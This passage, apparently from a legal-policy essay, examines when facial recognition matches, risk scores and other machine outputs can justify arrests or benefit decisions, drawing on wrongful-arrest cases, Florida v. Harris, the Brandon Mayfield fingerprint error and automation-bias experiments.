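Meredith also refused, for now, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. Kilmer had argued that no such law covered what he was accused of. Few courts have ruled on facial recognition because it is new, so a judge who thought Osorio's claim required a special rule about AI would probably have granted the immunity. Meredith therefore seems to have seen the case as an application of old rules about thin evidence.

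### Woodruff and Tolbert

Porcha Woodruff lost a similar case in Detroit. Police arrested her at home in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and held her for ten hours over a carjacking she had not committed. Judge Judith Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed the suit against the officer who had prepared the warrant because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). The officer had not been immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out.

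The same federal appeals court supervises the trial courts in both Kentucky and Michigan, so the different outcomes probably reflect different facts. After the software produced Woodruff's name, the victim picked her photograph from a line-up. An eyewitness identification is ordinarily enough for probable cause, so Detroit's officer had the probable cause that Kilmer allegedly lacked. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) argued in a brief in Woodruff's case that a witness identification based solely on a facial recognition result is inherently suggestive. If that is right, the line-up looked like a second ground for the arrest but added little to the software's match. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had also wrongly arrested, the city's officers may no longer arrest anyone solely because of a match or a line-up that directly follows one.

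In Cleveland, the question arose in a prosecution rather than a suit for damages. The facts here come from *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025), a case summary by the ACLU of Ohio, which supports the defence. A man was robbed and shot on 14 February 2024 and later died. A camera recorded the attack, but not clearly enough for the police to identify anyone. Days later, they saw surveillance footage of a man leaving an apartment about a block away and walking to a shop, and thought he looked like the killer. An intelligence centre searched for this man's face with Clearview AI software, which returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert.

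The detective then applied for a warrant to search Tolbert's home. His affidavit, the sworn statement that supports such an application, gave the impression that the intelligence centre had identified Tolbert as a suspect. It left out the facial recognition search and the photographs of other people. According to NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a summary of a brief by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and its allies, the detective had been warned that the result was only a lead. The police searched the apartment and found a handgun.

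Clearview may well have been right about the man on the way to the shop, but its result had no bearing on whether he was the killer. For that, the officers relied on their own impression that two figures in two videos looked alike. Even a perfectly accurate algorithm would not have filled this gap. *J.L.* fits this case better than it fits Osorio's, since the output helped identify a person but did not connect him to the crime. The word "identified" made this easy to miss, because a judge reading the affidavit could easily have taken it to mean that someone had recognised the killer.

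The trial judge, Richard McMonagle, suppressed the evidence in January 2025. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that he compared the match to information from an anonymous informant, which cannot establish probable cause on its own. Prosecutors appealed and won a temporary victory in *State v. Tolbert* (2025), where the Ohio Court of Appeals reversed the decision and sent the case back because McMonagle had skipped a step. The court did not decide how much weight a face match should carry.

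The missing step comes from *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). A defendant who shows that the police deliberately or recklessly put false statements in an affidavit can ask the judge to strike them and decide whether the rest still amounts to probable cause. In January 2026 the trial court found that the affidavit contained such statements and that the rest did not amount to probable cause, and it excluded the evidence again. The state appealed three days later. Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026) described the appeal as still pending in June.

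The *Franks* test works much like a test for independent grounds, meaning grounds that would meet the standard without the output. Prosecutors could reasonably reply that the police had more than a match, because Tolbert lived near the scene and resembled the killer on video. The trial court considered the remaining evidence and found it insufficient. If the police had found a witness who saw Tolbert with the victim's phone, the same misleading affidavit might still have supported the warrant.

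### The pattern in other suits

Other plaintiffs allege that the police had evidence against the match and did not use it. Robert Dillon lives in Fort Myers, Florida, and police in the Jacksonville area, on the other side of the state, connected him with an incident at a McDonald's. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer's warrant application omitted the low quality of the search image, Dillon's denial of involvement, and the mismatch between his distinctive features and the suspect's. It says the application also omitted that the suspect was supposedly a "regular" at the restaurant and that a number-plate database indicated Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county around that date. If these allegations are true, the officer made a commission error.

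Angela Lipps of Tennessee is suing the city of Fargo and one of its detectives for $10 million. Agraz (2026), in *Tennessee Grandmother Jailed Nearly Six Months After AI Facial Recognition Match*, reports that a facial recognition search linked Lipps to bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. She alleges that investigators pursued her despite evidence that she was in Tennessee at the time. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, a complaint quotes a Reno, Nevada, officer's testimony that an arrest based on a facial recognition match needed corroboration and that in the Reno case "there was none".

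CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. The harm can outlast the arrest. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes how a court separated an innocent man from his daughter and his police report remained on file after a judge ordered its removal. These cases cannot show how often matches are wrong, because a correct match rarely leads to a lawsuit or a news story. But the police could often have looked for the missing corroboration with little effort. Checking where Dillon's vehicles had been took one database query, which the police had already run.

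### When the lead is itself a stop

The distinction between a lead and a ground protects people less when following up the lead means stopping them. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes a US Border Patrol programme in which AI searches records from number-plate readers for "suspicious" driving patterns and flags vehicles for officers to pull over. In September 2025, an officer stopped a woman on a road trip through several states and told her that her driving pattern had been flagged in this way. Laperruque fears that software will begin to create the justification for police action.

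Unlike the revoked licence in *Glover*, a long or indirect drive is not an offence or an element of one. An officer who relied only on the flag would have to show why such a pattern suggests crime more than an innocent trip, such as a holiday. In practice, the officer may never have to show this, because the Supreme Court held in *Whren v. United States* (1996) that a traffic stop is reasonable if the police have probable cause to believe the driver broke a traffic law, whatever their real motive. An officer can therefore follow a flagged car and stop it for a minor violation, such as failing to signal.

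Wasserstrom's principle is least attractive in a case like this. The missed signal justifies the stop, and the flag only explains why the officer was watching. But the driver would not have been stopped without the flag, and people whom the software picks out will be stopped far more often than others who drive equally badly. Some American states regulate the search for a lead as well as its use. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) discusses state laws that require probable cause for a facial recognition search or limit it to serious crimes, and proposes special warrants for such searches.

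### The trained dog

American courts already accept a dog's alert, such as sitting down beside a car, as a ground for the police to search the car. The dog cannot explain the alert, and its handler does not know exactly what it smelled. A defender of facial recognition will therefore ask why a well-tested algorithm's match cannot be a ground too.

The leading case is *Florida v. Harris* (2013). A sheriff's officer stopped Clayton Harris for an expired number plate and saw that he was shaking and had an open can of beer. Harris refused to let him search the truck, so the officer walked a dog named Aldo around it. Aldo alerted at the driver's door handle. The officer searched the truck and found ingredients for making methamphetamine, none of which Aldo had been trained to detect. While Harris was on bail, the same officer stopped him again. Aldo alerted at the same handle, but the officer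 found nothing of interest in the truck.

Florida's supreme court had ruled that prosecutors must produce a full set of evidence on a dog's reliability, including records of how often its alerts in the field had been wrong. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement. If a genuine organisation has certified a dog after testing it in a controlled setting, a court can presume that its alert gives probable cause for a search, unless the defendant produces evidence to the contrary. A recent training programme can also support this presumption, which mattered because the certificate of Aldo, the dog in the case, had expired. The defendant must have a chance to challenge the dog's reliability, for instance by questioning the handler or arguing that the tests were too easy.

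Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, gave controlled tests more weight than field records. In the field, an alert may have been accurate even if the police find no drugs, because the dog may have smelled drugs that were there earlier. If the dog misses drugs and the police never search the car, nobody learns of the mistake. In a controlled test, the tester knows where the drugs are.

Dogs are a less reassuring model than *Harris* suggests. *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) tested 18 teams of dogs and handlers in rooms that contained no drugs or explosives. The researchers had told the handlers that a target scent might be present and that paper marked its location in some of the rooms. Handlers reported at least one alert in 123 of the 144 searches. Either the dogs picked up cues from handlers who expected to find something,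 or the handlers saw alerts that had not happened. This is a reason to test a dog and its handler together, without telling the handler whether or where a scent is present.

Critics of the technology find the comparison with human witnesses harder to answer. Courts routinely accept one eyewitness as enough for an arrest. Gary Wells and colleagues reported in 2020 that, in studies of real police line-ups, about a third of the witnesses who picked someone chose a stand-in known to be innocent. If an algorithm errs less often under comparable conditions, a court that accepted the witness but refused to count the algorithm's match would show the preference for human judgement that Woods criticises.

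### What a court would need to know about an algorithm

*Harris* offers a model for validating facial recognition, although the tests would have to measure somewhat different things. A court could adapt its questions like this:

| Question about a dog | Equivalent question about a facial recognition search |
|---|---|
| Did a genuine organisation test and certify the dog? | Did an independent body test this version of the algorithm? |
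| Did the tests include places without drugs? | Did the tests include searches for people who were not in the database? |
| Did the dog alert in conditions like those of its tests? | Was the suspect's image as clear as the test images, with similar lighting and a similar angle? |
| Could the handler have cued the dog? | Who chose this candidate from the results, and what else did that person know? |
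| Can the defence question the handler and examine the records? | Can the defence see the image, all the candidates, their scores and the test results? |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, independently tests facial recognition algorithms. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet, the state's justice department, would allow the police to use only algorithms that the institute has evaluated. The policy also calls for a minimum accuracy in all demographic groups, but leaves the percentage blank for each police force to fill in. Accuracy measured on clear photographs would also be a poor guide to accuracy on a grainy one. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in Williams' case describes facial recognition as especially unreliable when the picture is grainy or badly lit, when the suspect is not facing the camera,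 and when the police are trying to identify Black people.

The question about people missing from the database matters because the culprit's photograph may not be in it. A system that always returns its closest candidates will then return only innocent people, and one of them may look very much like the culprit. Such a lookalike becomes more likely as the database grows. A dog's task is different because it does not have to pick the most suspicious car in a city.

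The same complaint quotes Detroit's former police chief, James Craig, as saying that the software would misidentify someone "96 percent of the time" if the police used it by itself. The figure was an estimate, not the result of a controlled test. Taken at face value, it would rule out probable cause, which requires a fair probability, but it depends on what counts as a misidentification. Six of the eight photographs in the Tolbert search showed other people, so counting every photograph as an accusation would make most of them wrong, even if the software had found the right man. Such a list can be an excellent lead, but it could become a ground only after someone has measured how often the top-ranked person is the person in the image, under similar conditions and including searches for people who aren't in the database.

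None of this helps if the defence does not know that a search took place. Harris knew about Aldo because he was standing next to the truck, but Tolbert's lawyers had to discover the match before they could contest it. Fan (2025) proposes notice and disclosure before trial so that defendants can challenge identifications made with big data, and expert witnesses to teach juries how such identifications can fail.

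Even a fully validated match would differ from a drug dog's alert in what it permits. *Harris* concerned the search of a vehicle, which ends within minutes and shows whether the drugs are there. An arrest does not show whether the match was right. Lipps spent nearly six months in jail, by Agraz's account. The law uses the same term, probable cause, for both the search and the arrest, so this difference is not a decisive legal objection to using a validated match, but it is a good reason to demand a quick check first, particularly when the match can be tested against a work rota or bank card records.

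### Whether Osorio is about machines

Meredith's phrase about an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI" could mean that an arrest always needs something besides the software's output, however accurate the software is. It could also mean, more narrowly, that the match was not enough because nobody had shown how reliable it was. On that reading, a match might be enough if test results showed it was sufficiently reliable.

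The narrower reading fits better with the rest of American law. Under *Gates*, judges must weigh all the circumstances, and in *Harris* the Court rejected a fixed list of requirements for dogs. A categorical rule against machines would be hard to reconcile with either decision. McMonagle's comparison in the Tolbert case also supports the narrower reading. An anonymous informant's word is weak because the police cannot check the informant's record, but they can measure an algorithm's. Thorough testing can therefore make an algorithm less like an anonymous caller and more like an informant who has often been right before. Judging by the reported reasoning, Meredith did not have to decide in Osorio's case how much weight a validated match would carry.

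A practical argument supports the strict reading. A detective usually applies for a warrant without the suspect being present, so nobody is there to ask whether the test images were as blurred as the one from the bank. In *Harris*, the defence raised that kind of challenge afterwards, at a hearing where it could question Aldo's handler. A wrongly arrested person may wait for such a hearing in jail. A rule that a match alone is never enough protects that person on the first day, without requiring the detective or the judge to understand an accuracy study. The drawback is that the police must sometimes delay arresting a guilty person whom a good algorithm has correctly identified. Legislators may prefer the simple rule whatever the courts decide. ID Tech reports that a committee in New Jersey has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

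## Independent review: when has a person reached the conclusion themselves?

A rule that a face match needs corroboration protects a suspect only if the corroboration does not depend on the match. In Porcha Woodruff's case, the corroboration did depend on it, because the software had determined whose photograph the victim saw. A promise that officials will decide flagged benefit claims themselves has the same problem. Whether a review was independent may depend on when the reviewer formed a judgment, what they knew at the time, what grounds for the decision remain without the output, or what they would have done if the output had been wrong.

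### Four tests

Each of these gives a different test of independence:

- **Order:** the reviewer reached a judgement before seeing the output.
- **Evidence:** the reviewer had relevant information that the machine did not use.
- **Removal:** the remaining grounds would meet the legal standard without the output.
- **Error:** the reviewer would have disagreed if the output had been wrong.

A review can pass one test and fail another, as these invented examples show. The first three concern the £400 payments into Ruth Pettit's account.

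| Review | Order | Evidence | Removal | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official reads the bank data, decides the payments are wages, and then sees the flag | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| An official sees the flag and then obtains payslips for all six payments | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| An official sees the flag and demands repayment without opening a letter on file in which an employer confirms the wages | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
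| A technician tests a breath machine on a sample of known strength, then accepts its reading of a driver | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The official who reads the bank data first has only repeated the machine's reasoning. If the money was a loan from Pettit's brother, the official and the machine are both wrong for the same reason. The official with the payslips started from the machine's flag, but this does no harm because an employer would have no payslips for a brother's loan. If the official never opens the letter, the demand might survive an appeal, but the official has done nothing to protect Pettit from a mistake. The technician would notice a faulty machine but has no other evidence of how much the driver drank.

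The removal test matters most for deciding whether a decision has grounds besides the output, and the error test matters most for deciding whether a reviewer protects anyone. Judging first and having fresh evidence are valuable mainly because they make the reviewer more likely to notice a mistake. Even then, a reviewer may catch only some kinds of error. For example, an official who compares dates of birth will notice that the account belongs to another Ruth Pettit, but not that the money was a loan.

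The error test is hard to apply to a single case, because nobody sees what the reviewer would have done with a different output. An institution can apply it across many cases by inserting some wrong outputs and stopping any decision that follows from them. The software fault in Allegheny County created a similar test by accident.

How often reviewers agree with a system is poor evidence of whether they reached the conclusion themselves. In Catalonia, officials who use RisCanvi, a program that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials may be deferring to the program, or they may mostly be agreeing with low ratings that are correct.

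### A genuinely independent source

American courts have had to define when evidence that the police first found illegally counts as independently obtained. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Murray v. United States* (1988). According to the opinion, federal agents watched Michael Murray and James Carter drive two vehicles into a Boston warehouse in 1983 and leave about 20 minutes later. The agents had both vehicles followed and found marijuana in them. Several agents then forced their way into the warehouse, saw burlap-wrapped bales and left without touching them. They applied for a search warrant but did not mention that they had been inside. About eight hours after the break-in, they returned with the warrant and seized 270 bales.

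The Court held, by four votes to three, that the bales could be used as evidence if the search under the warrant was a "genuinely independent source". The search would not qualify if what the agents saw inside had prompted them to seek the warrant, or if they had told the magistrate about it and this had affected the magistrate's decision. The Court sent the case back for a trial judge to settle these points. It reasoned that the police should not benefit from breaking the law, but should not end up worse off than if they had obeyed it.

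This is stricter than the removal test. The agents' application never mentioned the break-in, so there was nothing to remove from it. Under *Murray*, an application can contain enough evidence for a warrant and still fail because the agents would not have written it if they had not illegally looked inside first.

It would be a mistake to apply *Murray* literally to facial recognition. The Court wanted to deny the police the benefit of an illegal act, but a face search is usually lawful, and the police may follow a lawful lead. A literal reading would rule out almost every case that began with a match, because the match prompts everything that follows.

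The disagreement about proof is the more useful part of *Murray* for machine outputs. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, said that a trial judge need not accept officers' assurances that they would have sought a warrant anyway. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought this was too little protection. The agents had not begun a warrant application, or even discussed one, before they broke in, and a defendant can hardly disprove what officers say they intended. Marshall feared that when the same team carries out both searches, the independence will be "illusory". He wanted facts that a court could verify, such as an application begun before the break-in. For him, the clearest case of independence was a separate investigation by people who knew nothing of what the illegal search had found.

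A reviewer who says "I would have decided the same without the score" is asking for the trust that Marshall refused to give the agents. Even a sincere reviewer may not know how much the score influenced them. Marshall's solution is easier to apply in an office than in a police raid, because software can record and timestamp the reviewer's opinion before it displays the output.

Such records matter most when investigators want to hide where a lead came from. They may find a second route to the same evidence and present it as the only one, which American lawyers call parallel construction. Suppose software names a suspect, a detective puts his photograph in a line-up, and the warrant application says only that a witness identified him. Every statement in the application is true, and it appears to pass the removal test because it contains no machine output, but the judge cannot tell that the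 witness's choice depended on the software.

The ACLU's brief in Woodruff's case quotes a 2024 *Washington Post* investigation. The *Post* obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations in which police in 15 states had used facial recognition. Authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the searches. Some of these omissions may not have been attempts to hide the lead.

### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

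On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, reconstructs what then went wrong.

Terry Green, an FBI examiner, marked seven features of the print, such as places where a ridge ended or split. He then searched IAFIS, a computer system that compared the print with those of tens of millions of people. It returned 20 candidates, ranked by similarity. Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, was fourth. The list did not include names. Green told the Office of the Inspector General that he knew only the candidate's FBI number and that the candidate's print came from a left index finger.

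Green concluded that Mayfield had left the print. John Massey, a retired examiner working on contract, verified the identification, and a unit chief, Michael Wieners, reviewed their results and agreed. The Spanish police reported on 13 April that their comparison was negative. The FBI examiners did not ask why, and two days later they repeated that they were "absolutely confident". The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, someone the authorities may detain to secure their testimony. Kenneth Moses, a fingerprint expert appointed by the court, also concluded that the print was Mayfield's. On 19 May, the Spanish police informed the FBI that it belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield was released the next day, after two weeks in custody, and the FBI apologised.

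*Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, a chapter of the inspector general's review, explains how the examiners came to see a match. Green had charted 15 features that the crime-scene print seemed to share with Mayfield's. Ten were real and roughly fitted both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's. The other five corresponded to nothing on Daoud's finger. They were blurred or ambiguous in the crime-scene print, and there was no sign that Green had noticed them before he looked at Mayfield's print.

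The seven features Green marked for the search recorded how he had read the crime-scene print before he saw any candidate. After comparing the print with Mayfield's, he changed the type or position of five of them, and each change brought his markings closer to Mayfield's print. Four of those five had been right the first time. Green told investigators that he routinely ignored his earlier markings when he compared prints. The inspector general's office called this circular reasoning, because Green was using Mayfield's print to interpret the evidence that was supposed to identify Mayfield.

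The examiners were also selective about which details counted. Wieners found a pair of tiny dots "very persuasive", but they appeared in only one version of Mayfield's print and were missing from another taken the same day. The upper left part of the crime-scene print plainly did not match Mayfield's print, and the examiners attributed that part to a separate touch.

Reviewers were divided on whether automation bias contributed to the misidentification. Some members of an international panel convened by the FBI thought that the power of the computer match had influenced Green. The inspector general's office disagreed, because IAFIS had ranked Mayfield only fourth and Green had searched at least seven other prints from Madrid without identifying anyone. It thought the resemblance between the prints, rather than faith in the computer, had misled the examiners.

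That explanation is more troubling for human review, because IAFIS had worked as intended. A search of a huge database finds the person who left a print if they are in the database, but it also finds the people whose prints are most likely to be mistaken for that print. Kenneth Smith, a panel member, had encountered 25 to 30 erroneous identifications in 14 years on a professional certification board, and all but one involved candidates from computer searches. This is what one would expect if such searches turn up close lookalikes, but it doesn't show how risky the searches are, since nobody counted the correct identifications.

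The agreement of four experienced examiners was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. Green had read the print before seeing any candidate, but discarded that reading. Wieners admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased him. Moses did not work for the FBI and had no reason to please it, but he examined the same two prints and noticed the same resemblance. He had never seen or read of prints from two different people that shared eight such features, so when he found eight here, he began to lean towards the FBI's conclusion.

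Because even Moses was misled, the inspector general's office did not find enough evidence to blame the FBI's verification procedure, but it noted that verifiers knew a colleague had already made an identification. Wieners had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. This could mean that the first examiners were extremely careful or that verification was a weak check.

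The investigation that followed the match also made the match seem more convincing. The laboratory's examiners did not know Mayfield's religion when they identified him, but they later learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. The inspector general's office concluded that this knowledge probably contributed to their failure to reconsider the match. Wieners conceded that they might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from washing-machine advertisements.

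### Does it help to judge first?

Mayfield's case suggests that people should interpret the evidence before they see what the machine has found. Experiments support this, but they also show that people may later abandon a good first judgement.

Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim, in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, asked examiners whether crime-scene prints were good enough to compare. Examiners were more inclined to say yes if they saw the crime-scene print next to another print than if they saw it alone. This happened even when the two did not match and the crime-scene print was highly unsuitable.

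The order in which a computer lists candidates may also matter. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, gave 23 qualified examiners, who believed this was ordinary casework, lists of 10 or 20 candidates for each of 160 crime-scene prints. Most lists did not contain the matching print. In the others, the researchers placed it at the top, near the top, low down or at the bottom. The examiners had to assess every candidate, which made 55,200 comparisons.

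Examiners failed to identify the matching print in 27.4% of the comparisons that included it. Its position in the list made no significant overall difference. But examiners spent longer on a match at the top, and when they worked quickly, they were more likely to miss one further down. Changing the similarity scores that the computer displayed had no such effect.

Examiners identified the wrong person 49 times, mostly from the top two places. When a list of 20 contained the right person, all four mistaken identifications were of someone ranked above that person. Dror and Wertheim attribute this to the ranking. However, they had moved only the matching print, so the wrong candidates near the top were also those the software had rated most similar. Resemblance may explain some of the errors, as it did with Mayfield. Of the 49 errors, 37 may have been clerical slips, because the examiner had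 marked more than one person on the same list. The low error rate is not very reassuring, since the database held only about 3,000 sets of fingerprints and so probably contained few close lookalikes.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested whether people judge a case differently when they see an AI's rating first. In the first of its two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw a rating from a supposed AI system, which agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group gave their own ratings before they saw the AI's, and the other did so afterwards. Both groups also had to confirm or change the AI's rating while it was on the screen.

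| What the researchers measured | Group that judged before seeing the AI's rating | Group that judged after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement accurate when the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own judgement accurate in both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Accurate when confirming or changing the AI's wrong rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who judged first did much better when the AI was wrong, but lost most of this advantage once they saw its rating. The remaining difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Only 25 of the 150 accepted the AI's wrong rating, while 67 settled on "medium", which counted as inaccurate. It can be reasonable to become less certain when a competent adviser disagrees, but the participants had no information about how accurate the AI was, and the witness statements clearly pointed the other way.

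In a second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries rated the probability of guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. When the AI wrongly indicated guilt, people who had not yet seen its rating gave an average of 18.1, compared with 28.2 for those who had. When it wrongly indicated innocence, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. Correct advice made no significant difference, so its apparent benefit in the first experiment may not be reliable. After seeing the AI's ratings, only about three in ten people in each group responded accurately in all three cases where it was wrong.

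The participants were not judges, but their results resemble Green's behaviour in the Mayfield case. Passing the order test achieves little if the reviewer can then quietly replace a sound first judgement. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* suggests letting the person decide, using the machine for a second opinion, and having somebody else examine any disagreement. It cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which a second opinion helped people predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who made a prediction, saw an algorithm's and then predicted again were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's first or never saw it.

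### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have developed linear sequential unmasking to protect an examiner's first judgement. *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), a letter to a forensic science journal, proposed it as a way to reduce bias. The examiner studies the crime-scene evidence and writes down what it shows before seeing the suspect's sample. The examiner may revise the first reading afterwards but has to record the change, so that anyone checking the work can tell which features the examiner saw before the comparison.

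Researchers later expanded the method to cover other kinds of forensic decision. The new version also takes into account how objective and relevant each piece of information is and how strongly it could bias the examiner. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, reports that laboratories had little practical guidance on how to do this and describes a tool that researchers created to help.

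The FBI changed its fingerprint procedure in this way after Mayfield's arrest. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, reports that examiners must now complete and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before they look at any known print. The office had earlier concluded that this would probably have prevented the circular reasoning. It is less certain that it would have prevented the arrest, because Mayfield's and Daoud's prints would still have roughly shared ten features, and eight were enough to persuade Moses.

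The procedure takes time, and someone other than the examiner often has to control who sees what. If that person misjudges what is relevant, the examiner may not get useful information, such as the kind of surface a print came from. First readings are also sometimes wrong, and an examiner who has to justify every change may leave a mistake uncorrected. The rule should therefore require a record of changes without discouraging examiners from making them.

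A benefits office would face a further difficulty, because an official who receives Pettit's file from the fraud-detection system already knows that it has been flagged. The office could hide this by mixing in files chosen at random, though it would then also have to check people whom nobody suspects. The official would read the bank data and Pettit's declarations, write down where the money probably came from, and only then see the system's answer. Unmasking would protect that first judgement from the machine's influence, but the judgement would still be a guess without the payslip or the brother's letter.

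The delay is hardest to justify when the machine is much more accurate than the reviewer, because the reviewer's unaided opinion then has little value as an alternative to the output. That opinion may still be worth recording if the reviewer has information that the machine lacks, since a disagreement could reveal a case that the machine was not built to handle.

### Witnesses who see the machine's pick

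Facial recognition can mislead even honest witnesses with good memories. If a search returns an innocent lookalike and the police put that person in a line-up, the witness sees a face that closely resembles the culprit's. The others in the line-up usually look less like the culprit because no algorithm selected them for their resemblance. The ACLU's brief describes such a line-up, with one candidate from the software and five people chosen by the police.

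Because the software selects people who look like the culprit, the witness is quite likely to pick its candidate whether or not that person is guilty. Treating the match and the identification as separate evidence counts the same resemblance twice. If the police had instead found a suspect because his car was near the scene, the witness's identification would be much stronger evidence, since an innocent owner of the car would have no particular reason to look like the culprit.

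The examiners in the Mayfield case were in a similar position to such a witness. The inspector general's office observed that a misleadingly close fingerprint is far more likely to come from a database search than from a suspect whom investigators found in some other way. Examiners may therefore need to demand a closer match for a computer's candidates than for an ordinary suspect.

A witness can still add something if they remember a detail that was not in the image. If a victim told the police before the search that the robber had a scar on his wrist, and the candidate has one, the software cannot have selected him for it. The detail must be on record before the witness sees the candidate, or the police may not be able to tell whether the witness remembered the scar or noticed it in the photograph. A fairer line-up, in which everyone looked as much like the image as the candidate did, might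 also help because the witness could not choose by general resemblance alone. But with so many lookalikes, the witness might pick an innocent person or nobody.

Location records and stolen goods avoid the problem altogether, because their connection to the crime does not depend on what the suspect looks like.

### When knowing the answer does no harm

Someone who knows the machine's answer can sometimes still check it properly. It takes some work to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633. Someone who is told that they are 89 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication, and the result will be the same however much they trust the person who told them. A mathematician can likewise check a proof that someone else found, and Pettit's official can check a payslip even if the flag led the official to find it.

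This is a good objection to making the order test a requirement. The Spanish police knew whom the FBI had identified and still rejected the match, so knowing an answer does not force anyone to accept it. Independence depends on whether the output directs the reviewer to something that would look different if the output were wrong, and whether the reviewer examines it. The payslip meets this condition when the official checks the name, date and amount, and contacts the employer if there is any doubt that it is genuine.

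Legal evidence is rarely as self-contained as a multiplication, though. No further fact can overturn the conclusion of a valid mathematical proof, but a payslip may be genuine while another document shows that Pettit had already reported the income to a different office. An official who starts from the machine's answer may confirm everything it points to and never look for what it omits. A judge given a drafted ruling might do the same. A proper check therefore includes a search for evidence against the output.

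Checking also works badly when the evidence, unlike a multiplication, is open to interpretation. Green could examine both fingerprints for as long as he liked, but the crime-scene print was unclear enough for him to find features that were not there. The blurrier a print or photograph is, the more useful it is for examiners to record what they see in it before they see the candidate.

Facial recognition software selects candidates who look like the person on the video. An official who confirms the resemblance, even from clear images, has therefore only established that the software worked as designed. The resemblance cannot confirm that the software selected the right person, because an innocent lookalike would also pass this check.

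A bare verdict, such as "undeclared income: high risk" with no record of the payments behind it, gives the reviewer even less to examine. But Pettit's official can ask what else would be true if the verdict were right. If Pettit has a job, an employer should have payroll records, and if she is repaying or receiving a loan, somebody should be able to explain the transfers. The official is then using the verdict as a lead, and the answers can become independent grounds for the decision.

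A judge who receives a risk score, as in Loomis's case, can check whether the program used the right age and number of convictions, but no document can confirm that the defendant will commit a future crime.

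## Reasons: what a decision-maker must be able to say

A reviewer who has checked a machine's output still has to tell the person affected why the decision went against them. Officials usually do this in a letter and judges in a written judgment. The reasons they write down may have little to do with their actual reasons for the decision, and a language model can now write the text for them.

### Why the law asks for reasons

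Reasons give the person affected something specific to contest, which is why *Goldberg v. Kelly* required New York to state them before it stopped anyone's welfare payments. They also let a court check the decision. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a Spanish court had ordered a tenant's eviction without mentioning his argument that the landlord had sued too late. The European Court of Human Rights found the proceedings unfair because nobody could tell whether the Spanish court had rejected the argument or overlooked it. But courts only have to answer arguments that could decide the case.

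The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer described another effect in *Giving Reasons* (1995). A reason is normally more general than the decision it supports, so giving one commits the decision-maker, at least provisionally, to deciding similar cases the same way. Writing the reason down makes its weakness easy to see. An official who writes that equal monthly payments from a private person are wages would have to treat every claimant whose flatmate pays half the rent as an employee.

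### Causes, motives and support

Suppose the official demands the money from Pettit, and somebody asks why. One answer is that the official was behind on the week's target, which is a cause. Another is that the official believed the flag meant undeclared wages, which is the reason the official acted on. A third is that an unopened payslip in the file shows Pettit was earning, which supports the demand even though it played no part in the official's decision.

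In philosophy, a motivating reason is one that someone acts on, and a normative reason is one that really counts in favour of the act. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people who are subject to automated decisions need normative reasons, and that motivating ones are often impossible to get. They give the example of a judge who must decide whether "navigable waters" in an American statute include wetlands. Whether the judge privately wants to protect wetlands has no bearing on how persuasive the interpretation is. Likewise, an appeal court examines the reasons a trial judge gave and does not try to find out what moved the judge, except in extreme cases such as bribery.

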